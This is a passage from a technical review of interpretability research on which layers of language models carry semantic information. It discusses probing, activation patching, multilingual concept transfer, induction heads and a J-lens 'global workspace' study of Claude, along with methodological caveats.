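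The double peak is clearest in the attention and MLP outputs. A dip in these outputs doesn't mean the model has lost the information, because what earlier layers wrote can still be in the residual stream. The layers in the dip may be adding something else.

In a test with longer texts, Bogdan added the same filler of about 100 words after each short text and read the vector at the filler's last word. In the larger model, information about the original objects became easier to read during the dip and was strongest in the residual stream around layer 35. Bogdan speculates that one sequence of layers may process nearby words while another gathers information from the whole text, or that the model may use the wider context to update what it computed at the first peak. The timing fits both explanations.

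The filler also moved the peaks to deeper layers in the smaller model. The classifier still had to predict the same facts about the same objects, so the shift comes from reading a later position, not from a more abstract question. Comparing a small and a large model at different positions could create a similar shift unrelated to size.

In layers 40 to 70 of the larger model, the accuracy for attention outputs also tends to alternate between high and low from one layer to the next. Bogdan measured this by correlating each change in accuracy with the next one, which gave an average of −0.33. This alone is weak evidence of a real pattern, since independent random noise at each layer would give −0.5. Better evidence is that the same layers tended to be high or low in different experiments, with a correlation between experiments of 0.31 in the larger model and 0.06 in the smaller one. The best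 layer in such a region may therefore be just one of several similar layers a short distance apart.

The 70B model has also had instruction tuning, and the 3B model has not, so size isn't the only difference between them.

### Sixteen models and one narrow task

In *Knowing Before Answering*, Huq, Child and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models with 90 million to 32 billion parameters on a task from retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system finds documents and gives them to a language model along with a question. They used a probe on one layer to predict whether the documents contained the answer, lacked it, or contained conflicting answers. The probe's input was the layer's vector at the last token of the prompt.

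Each prompt had five documents, and the researchers replaced names and other details with invented ones so that a model couldn't rely on facts from its training data. They made all three versions of each of 2,391 questions. The probes reached 69% to 91% accuracy on test questions, compared with 33% for guessing. A classifier that used only the words of the prompt reached 36%, and probes trained on shuffled labels averaged 33%, so the probes are very unlikely to succeed just by recognising particular words. Most comparisons of layers have weaker safeguards against this.

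In most models, accuracy peaked in the middle or upper middle of the network and then declined. Huq and colleagues report that the relative position of the peak was broadly similar across model sizes. Their comparison covers the widest range of sizes of any of these, and it favours the proportional hypothesis. Lad and colleagues also support this hypothesis with their finding that a word's sense is easiest to read around the middle of the network across model sizes.

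Several models don't fit:

- Falcon-H1-Tiny-90M peaked earlier than all the others, possibly because it combines attention with Mamba's recurrent mechanism.
- OLMo-3.1-32B also peaked unusually early. Huq and colleagues suggest that its further training may have made the information easier to read in early layers.
- The accuracy of Granite-3.1-8B jumped up and down from layer to layer, so its best layer means less.
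- In Falcon3-7B-1.58bit, a model with very low numerical precision, a probe on attention weights did best extremely early, while probes on the residual stream and the MLP outputs had their usual peaks in the middle.

The two models that peaked unusually early are the smallest and the largest of the 16. That rules out a simple trend with size, but the remaining models, which agree with each other, range only from 1 to 27 billion parameters. Four of the 16 are versions of the same 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, so they count as one model when comparing sizes.

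The four versions that Huq and colleagues tested were the original model and three stages of further training, including instruction tuning. Their accuracy curves had almost the same shape and peaked at similar layers, and further training mainly raised the accuracy. This makes instruction tuning a less likely cause of the double peak in Llama 3.3 70B, though the tasks are very different. The result also agrees with the weaker evidence from text embeddings that tuning leaves the peak roughly where it was.

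Detecting a conflict requires semantic information, because the model has to find two answers to the same question and compare them, but it is a narrower task than processing meaning in general. The probe also reads the position where the model is about to answer, and the prompt restricts the model to the documents, so part of what the probe detects may be preparation for answering or declining. The result is therefore better evidence about when a model has evaluated its documents than about when it has worked out the meaning of a word or sentence.

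### Topic clusters in GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 9B

*An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability*, an exploratory 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, suggests another answer. It compared GPT-2 small with Google's 42-layer Gemma 2 9B. Its author wrote 241 sets of short texts, each expressing one idea in different forms, such as "8-3", "Eight minus three" and "Three less than eight". The author used sparse autoencoders to turn each text into a list of active features, then tested whether texts on the same topic had more similar features than texts on different topics.

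In both models, average cosine similarity was higher for the same topic in different forms than for different topics. The averages were 0.50 and 0.14 in GPT-2 small, and 0.83 and 0.70 in Gemma. But topic clusters appeared at all the tested layers of GPT-2 small and only at the last tested layer of Gemma. If size caused this difference, semantic information would move further towards the output in larger models than the proportional hypothesis predicts.

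However, these models differ in architecture and training data as well as size, and each needs its own autoencoders. Gemma's autoencoders activate about 7% to 38% of their features for a given text, compared with about 1% for GPT-2 small, so even unrelated texts share many active features. This overlap could hide topic clusters in the earlier layers. Subtracting the average feature vector from each text's vector before comparing texts would reduce this problem.

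The post reports tests of layers 6, 8, 10 and 11 in GPT-2 small and layers 23, 30, 37 and 41 in Gemma. Counting from 0, these are at nearly the same relative depths in both models, from just under 0.6 to 1.0 (the final layer), and none are in the first half. The post describes topic clusters as emerging in GPT-2's early layers, but the earliest layer tested is past the midpoint, so the clusters could have formed at any layer up to that one.

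Some of the topic categories are also defined by style or language, such as formal English, social media posts and languages other than English, so texts can cluster for those reasons. In the same study, the features most specific to one category mostly responded to the form of a text, such as mathematical symbols. A later cluster in Gemma could therefore reflect a difference in how the two models represent style as easily as a difference in where they represent meaning.

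## Do interventions on larger models find the same pattern?

Patching experiments suggest that larger models often use semantic information in their middle layers, but most of them trace only a single question or word through the layers. Their most consistent finding is that information about what to do with the text reaches the end of the prompt before the answer does.

### Moving a question between prompts

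Variengien and Winsor patched 18 models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Falcon and Llama 2 families, ranging from GPT-2 small (125 million parameters by their count) to Llama 2 70B. They used ORION, a set of 15 tasks in which the model must retrieve a word. Each prompt consists of a context $C$, such as a story, and a request $R$, such as a question about it. The correct answer is $R(C)$. Within a task, every request makes sense for every context, so they can be recombined freely.

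Suppose prompt $x_1$ tells a story set in Valencia and asks for the city, while prompt $x_2$ tells a story about Bob in Paris and asks for the main character's name. The researchers run the model on $x_2$ but replace the residual stream at the last token with the vector from $x_1$, one layer at a time.

In Pythia-2.8b, which has 32 layers, the answer depends on the layer:

| Patched layer | Answer | What the patch transfers |
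|---|---|---|
| Before 13 | Bob, $R_2(C_2)$ | Nothing that changes the answer |
| 15–16 | Paris, $R_1(C_2)$ | The question |
| 27 and above | Valencia, $R_1(C_1)$ | The answer |

The answer "Valencia" is almost unavoidable, as with other late patches at the position where the model answers. The answer "Paris" is much more informative because the first prompt never mentions Paris and the second doesn't ask for a city. The later layers must have applied the first prompt's question to the second prompt's story.

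Variengien and Winsor measured how well the transfer works by dividing the probability of the combined answer by the probability the model normally gives correct answers. At the best layer, this ratio was at least 70% in 98 of 106 combinations of model and task. They report that for one question-answering task, the transfer works in a span of layers between 40% and 80% of the depth in every model that can solve the task. The span looked the same in Falcon models with and without instruction fine-tuning. In Llama 2 70B, the best layers for all tasks were layers 39 to 43 of 80, about halfway through the model.

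The evidence for GPT-2 is narrower than the total of 106 suggests. The study includes only combinations of model and task in which the model answers more than 70% of the prompts correctly. GPT-2 small always answers the simplest questions about a story correctly, but only models with more than about 6 billion parameters can solve every task. So the result for the smallest models is about easy retrieval from a short text. Most of the evidence that the pattern holds across tasks comes from larger models.

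The main exception is a task with random strings, in which the model sees pairs such as "etmNX:TzgIS" and must supply the second half when the first half appears again. In most models, the layer where the transfer worked best was earlier for this task than for the others, and in large models the transfer largely failed. Variengien and Winsor suggest that large models may look up the string and copy its partner in overlapping layers, so that no single layer separates the two steps.

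### Arriving in the middle

Variengien and Winsor's patches show that the request is present at the last token by the middle layers. This is slightly different from their conclusion that the middle layers process the request. In Pythia-2.8b, accuracy on the combined answer jumps from chance to its normal level between layers 14 and 15. They doubt that one layer could turn a whole question into a usable request, and suggest that the model does much of this work earlier, at the tokens of the question, and that attention then copies the result to the last token at layer 15.

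If so, the experiment shows when the model passes on the question's meaning, but not when it worked that meaning out. Patching the question's own tokens, one layer at a time, would be a better test of that.

The transferred vector seems to encode what the question means. The patch also works when one prompt puts the question before the story and the other puts it after, so the vector can't depend on one layout. But each request asks for a single attribute, such as a name, a city or an occupation, so a vector that only marks the kind of word to look for would be enough to produce these results.

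The tasks include factual recall, such as naming the continent Muhammad Ali lived on. In this task, the patch transfers the relation ("on which continent") and leaves the person unchanged. This matches the order Geva and colleagues inferred for GPT-2 XL, where the relation reaches the last token before attention extracts the answer.

Retrieval happens at similar depths for different prompts, but mostly different components carry it out. Variengien and Winsor looked for the attention heads and MLPs in Pythia-2.8b that contribute most directly to the answer. Only 18% of the top contributors were the same from one prompt to another, compared with 73% to 83% when the measurement was repeated on the same prompt. Some heads retrieved the city only if it was a particular one, such as Cusco.

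The transfer is also useful for counteracting misleading text. A misleading sentence in Russian, repeated seven times between the story and the question, reduced Pythia-12b's accuracy in naming the story's city to 15.5%. Patching in the request vector from a single clean prompt restored it to 97.5%. The prompt still contained the misleading text, so the distraction must act largely through the vector at the last token. The test used only questions about the city, and it is unclear how well the method would work for requests that need answers longer than one word.

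### Language before concept

If middle layers represent meaning independently of wording, researchers should be able to move a concept from one language to another. Dumas, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Llamas Process Multilingual Text?*, tried this in Llama 2 7B, whose 32 layers they number from 0. Their prompts give several examples of word translations and end just before the last translation, which the model has to supply.

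In the main experiment, the source prompt asks for a German word in Italian and the target prompt asks for a French word in Chinese. Say the German word means "book" and the French one means "lemon". The researchers replaced the vector at the last token of the target prompt with the one from the source prompt, and added up the probabilities of all the ways to begin each possible answer. They averaged the results over 200 pairs of prompts:

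| Patched layer | Approximate relative depth | Most likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | 0.03–0.38 | "Lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | 0.41–0.53 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| 16–31 | 0.53–1.00 | "Book" in Italian |

The last token's vector therefore determines the output language before it determines the concept. This is the same order as in ORION, with the output language as the request and the word to translate as the content. Between layers 12 and 16, the vector determines that the answer will be in Italian but not yet what it will mean. Someone who studied only that position could easily conclude that the middle layers choose the language and later layers handle meaning.

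The concept is available earlier at the word itself. Dumas and colleagues replaced the vectors at the last token of the word to translate, from layer $j$ up to the top. For any $j$ from 0 to 15, the model gave the source concept in the target language ("book" in Chinese). When $j$ was 16 or higher, the swap came too late, because attention had started to move the concept to the end of the prompt.

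This still allows two explanations. The model could represent "book" in a form shared by all languages, or it could have a separate route from German to Chinese, another from French to Chinese, and so on. To distinguish them, Dumas and colleagues averaged the vectors for one concept from prompts in five input languages. Write the vector for concept $C$ in language $i$ as a shared part plus a language part, $z_C + z_i$. The average over $k$ languages is then

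$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(z_C + z_i) = z_C + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_i$$

Translation worked better with a vector for "book" averaged across languages than with a single vector. Averaging keeps the concept intact and blurs the language-specific parts. If every language had its own unrelated vector for "book", the average would match none of them and translation should get worse. Averaging over different prompts in the same pair of languages did not help, so the improvement depends on mixing languages.

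Replacing vectors only from layer 15 upwards was enough, so the shared form exists by about the midpoint of the model. It could have formed much earlier, since the experiment sets no lower limit on the layer where it first appears. Dumas and colleagues found the same behaviour in Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen1.5 7B and Llama 2 70B, but caution that they tested only very simple translation prompts.

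They designed the experiment to test a proposal by Wendler and colleagues (2024), who had applied the logit lens to Llama 2. In the middle layers, the lens often ranked the English word for the answer above the word in the output language, which overtook it in later layers. Wendler and colleagues suggested that the model works with concepts that are shared across languages but lie closer to English words. The patching results are stronger evidence for shared concepts than the lens results, but they provide little evidence about whether those concepts lie closer to English.

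Larger models may share more features between languages. Anthropic reported in 2025 that the proportion of features active across languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. This comparison covers only two models, and a higher proportion of shared features doesn't imply that the sharing happens at a different depth.

GPT-2 is a poor subject for these tests because OpenAI removed most non-English pages from its training data. If a patch failed to move "book" from German to Chinese in GPT-2, the most likely reason would be that the model can barely process either language. A fairer test would swap synonyms or paraphrases within English, as the ORION prompts with different layouts do to some extent.

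### Copying a word or its meaning

Studying attention heads is another way to separate a concept from its wording. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) examines whether models copy text one token at a time or as whole units. The models split "waxwing", the name of a bird, into "w", "ax" and "wing". A head that copies only the next token will make "w" more likely, while a head that already carries the whole word should also make "ax" more likely one step later.

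Feucht and colleagues searched four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters for heads of the second kind, by patching each head's output and measuring the probability of the second token. These heads were concentrated in the early to middle layers. Heads that copy single tokens were more scattered and more often in late layers.

Removing the concept heads from Llama 2 7B made the model worse at translating lists of words and at giving synonyms and antonyms, but it could still copy lists exactly. Without the token heads, it failed to copy nonsense strings but could still translate. With 32 token heads removed, the model paraphrased a sentence it was supposed to copy, keeping most of the meaning but changing some of the words.

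This is direct evidence that a task involving meaning depends on heads in the lower half and middle of a model, while a similar task without meaning does not. The separation was weaker for single-token words, and the effects of removing token heads were less clear in Pythia 6.9B. The heads transfer meanings from one position to another, so the meaning of "waxwing" must be built at its last token before these heads copy it.

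### Narrow and broad concepts

In *Conceptual Hierarchies within LLMs*, Almeida, Zhu and Ning (2026) examined whether models store narrow concepts, such as a kind of dish, in earlier layers than broad ones, such as food. They tested six models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on concepts from three categories: animals, food and trees.

One of their prompts states that a yellow spice from a root is turmeric. They took the vector at "turmeric" after layer $\ell$ and put it in the place of "cherry" in "The color of a cherry is". If $z$ is the model's score for "yellow", the effect of the patch is

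$$\Delta_\ell = z_{\text{patched}} - z_{\text{original}}$$

Each noun's layer number is the average of the five layers with the largest effects, with more weight on larger effects. A concept's layer number is the average over its nouns. The test was whether the narrower of two concepts had the lower number, which should happen about half the time if depth is unrelated to breadth.

| Model | Animals | Food | Trees |
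|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 62% | 71% | 22% |
| Mistral 7B | 53% | 67% | 58% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 67% | 73% | 89% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 58% | 78% | 78% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 74% | 76% | 76% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 50% | 63% | 69% |

Almeida and colleagues summarise their results by saying that narrower concepts come first in about 61% to 78% of cases. Twelve of the 18 percentages are in that range, and the other six vary from 22% to 89%. The results for food are the most consistent.

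The statistical tests probably overstate the certainty. The percentages for trees are consistent with 45 comparisons, but these involve only six broader concepts, with seven or eight narrower ones under each. If one broad concept has a high layer number, it comes out higher in nearly all its comparisons. The tests count these as separate evidence, which may be why trees give both the lowest and the highest figure in the table.

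It is also doubtful that the method finds where a concept is stored. An early vector at "turmeric" may only identify the spice, with later MLPs adding its colour, as they add information about the Space Needle in GPT-2 XL. Patching the early layer would then work even though "yellow" comes from a later one. Because the study compares only the order of two averages, its result would also be the same whether both concepts were in the first third of the model or both near the top.

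### A workspace in Claude

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), which Anthropic published on 6 July 2026, borrows an idea from neuroscience. According to global workspace theory, the brain does most of its processing in specialised systems, and people become aware of information when it enters a shared space that many of these systems can read. The paper looks for something with a similar function in Claude, and takes no position on whether the model has experiences.

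They began with concepts that the model is in a position to put into words. To find them, they developed the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A small change to the vector $h_\ell(t)$ at position $t$ slightly changes the final vectors at that position and all later ones. The Jacobian is the matrix of these rates of change. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over positions and over 1,000 texts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_L(t')}{\partial h_\ell(t)}\right], \qquad \text{J-lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{LN}(J_\ell h_\ell)\,W_U\big)$$

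If $J_\ell$ were the identity matrix, this would be the logit lens. The average estimates what later layers usually do with a vector, so it shows which words the vector tends to make the model output, now or later in the text. On prompts with an unstated intermediate step, Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens tends to show the answer instead of that step.

Most of the results are for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The main tests were repeated on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and some analyses used Opus 4.6. The 25 sampled layers are evenly spaced and numbered from 0 to 100, so a layer number is roughly a percentage of depth.

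In about the first third of the model, the lens output is mostly noise. Abstract words then appear, and the next token replaces them in the last few layers. The layers between the noise and the next token span more than the middle third of the model, and some of their activity comes late. When Opus 4.5 works out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens ranks the intermediate result 21 first at around layer 71, 42 about eight layers later, and the answer, 49, only in the final layers. Patching confirmed that the calculation depends on these depths.

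The noise in the first third of the layers doesn't show that early layers lack semantic information. The J-lens approximates all the layers above a given layer with one matrix, and this approximation is likely to be least accurate for early layers, which have the most layers above them. It also covers only single-token words, so it can miss a concept that takes several tokens to name.

### Swapping an unspoken thought

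The causal tests exchange one concept for another. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to think of a spider without mentioning it. Let $V$ hold the J-lens directions for "spider" and "ant", and let $c = V^{+}h$ be the coordinates of the vector $h$ along them, where $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$. The researchers swap the two coordinates and leave the rest of the vector alone:

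$$h \leftarrow h + V\big(\mathrm{swap}(c) - c\big)$$

After the swap, the model's top answer changes from 8 to 6. When the model is asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", swapping the English directions for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer" changes its answer from the Chinese word for "big" to the Chinese word for "long". This agrees with the evidence for shared concepts in Llama 2, and here the shared concept has an English label.

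The larger tests had mixed success:

| Test | What the researchers swapped | New answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| 50 questions with an unspoken step | J-lens directions for the step | 54% in Haiku, 70% in Sonnet, 70% in Opus |
| 192 swaps, such as France for China, across 16 kinds of question | J-lens directions for the word | 40%, or 53% at double strength |
| 90 questions with an unspoken step | The part of a concept's vector that J-lens directions can express | 61% |
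| The same 90 questions | The rest of that vector | 28% |

The last two rows matter most for the workspace claim. The part of a concept's vector that J-lens directions can express accounts for only about 10% to 15% of the vector's variance, but it has more than twice the effect of the remainder. When the researchers also prevented the remainder from changing the J-lens coordinates in later layers, the remainder's success rate fell from 28% to 6%.

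One objection is that the direction for "spider" might already contain some of the answer "8". To test this, the researchers made the swaps over different ranges of layers. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the model than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model uses the concept before it has the answer. But each swap covers every token position and a band of layers, so these tests can't identify a particular layer where the model represents "spider".

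### Meaning outside the workspace

Some uses of meaning bypass the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and swapped the directions for "Spanish" and "French" at the question's tokens. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model then answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence that they had inserted. The model evidently also represents the language in another form, which it uses for these tasks. The effect was consistent, but the test had only eight passages.

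Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens directions at each position over a range of layers. This mainly harmed multi-step reasoning, and they list recalling a single fact among the tasks the model can perform without the workspace. So even if the workspace is exactly where they place it, it isn't the model's only semantic stage. It seems to hold concepts that the model needs to report or combine in a new way.

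The published responses don't yet amount to an independent replication. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) is a commentary by two of the neuroscientists who developed the workspace model. Anthropic invited their commentary (*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). They had discussed the work with an Anthropic researcher while it was in progress, and Anthropic changed the study partly in response to their questions. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, which makes the method easier to check but doesn't repeat the large swap tests. Outside researchers can't repeat those tests on Claude because its weights aren't public.

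Researchers could remove the most active J-lens directions from GPT-2 XL. Completing "The Space Needle is in downtown" requires a single fact, so if GPT-2 XL resembles Claude, it should still answer "Seattle". Restoring clean MLP outputs at "le", the last token of "Space Needle", should also still help the model recover the answer after noise is added to the subject. These results would mean that the recall Meng and colleagues traced in GPT-2 XL and the workspace in Claude are different processes, although both involve layers near the middle.
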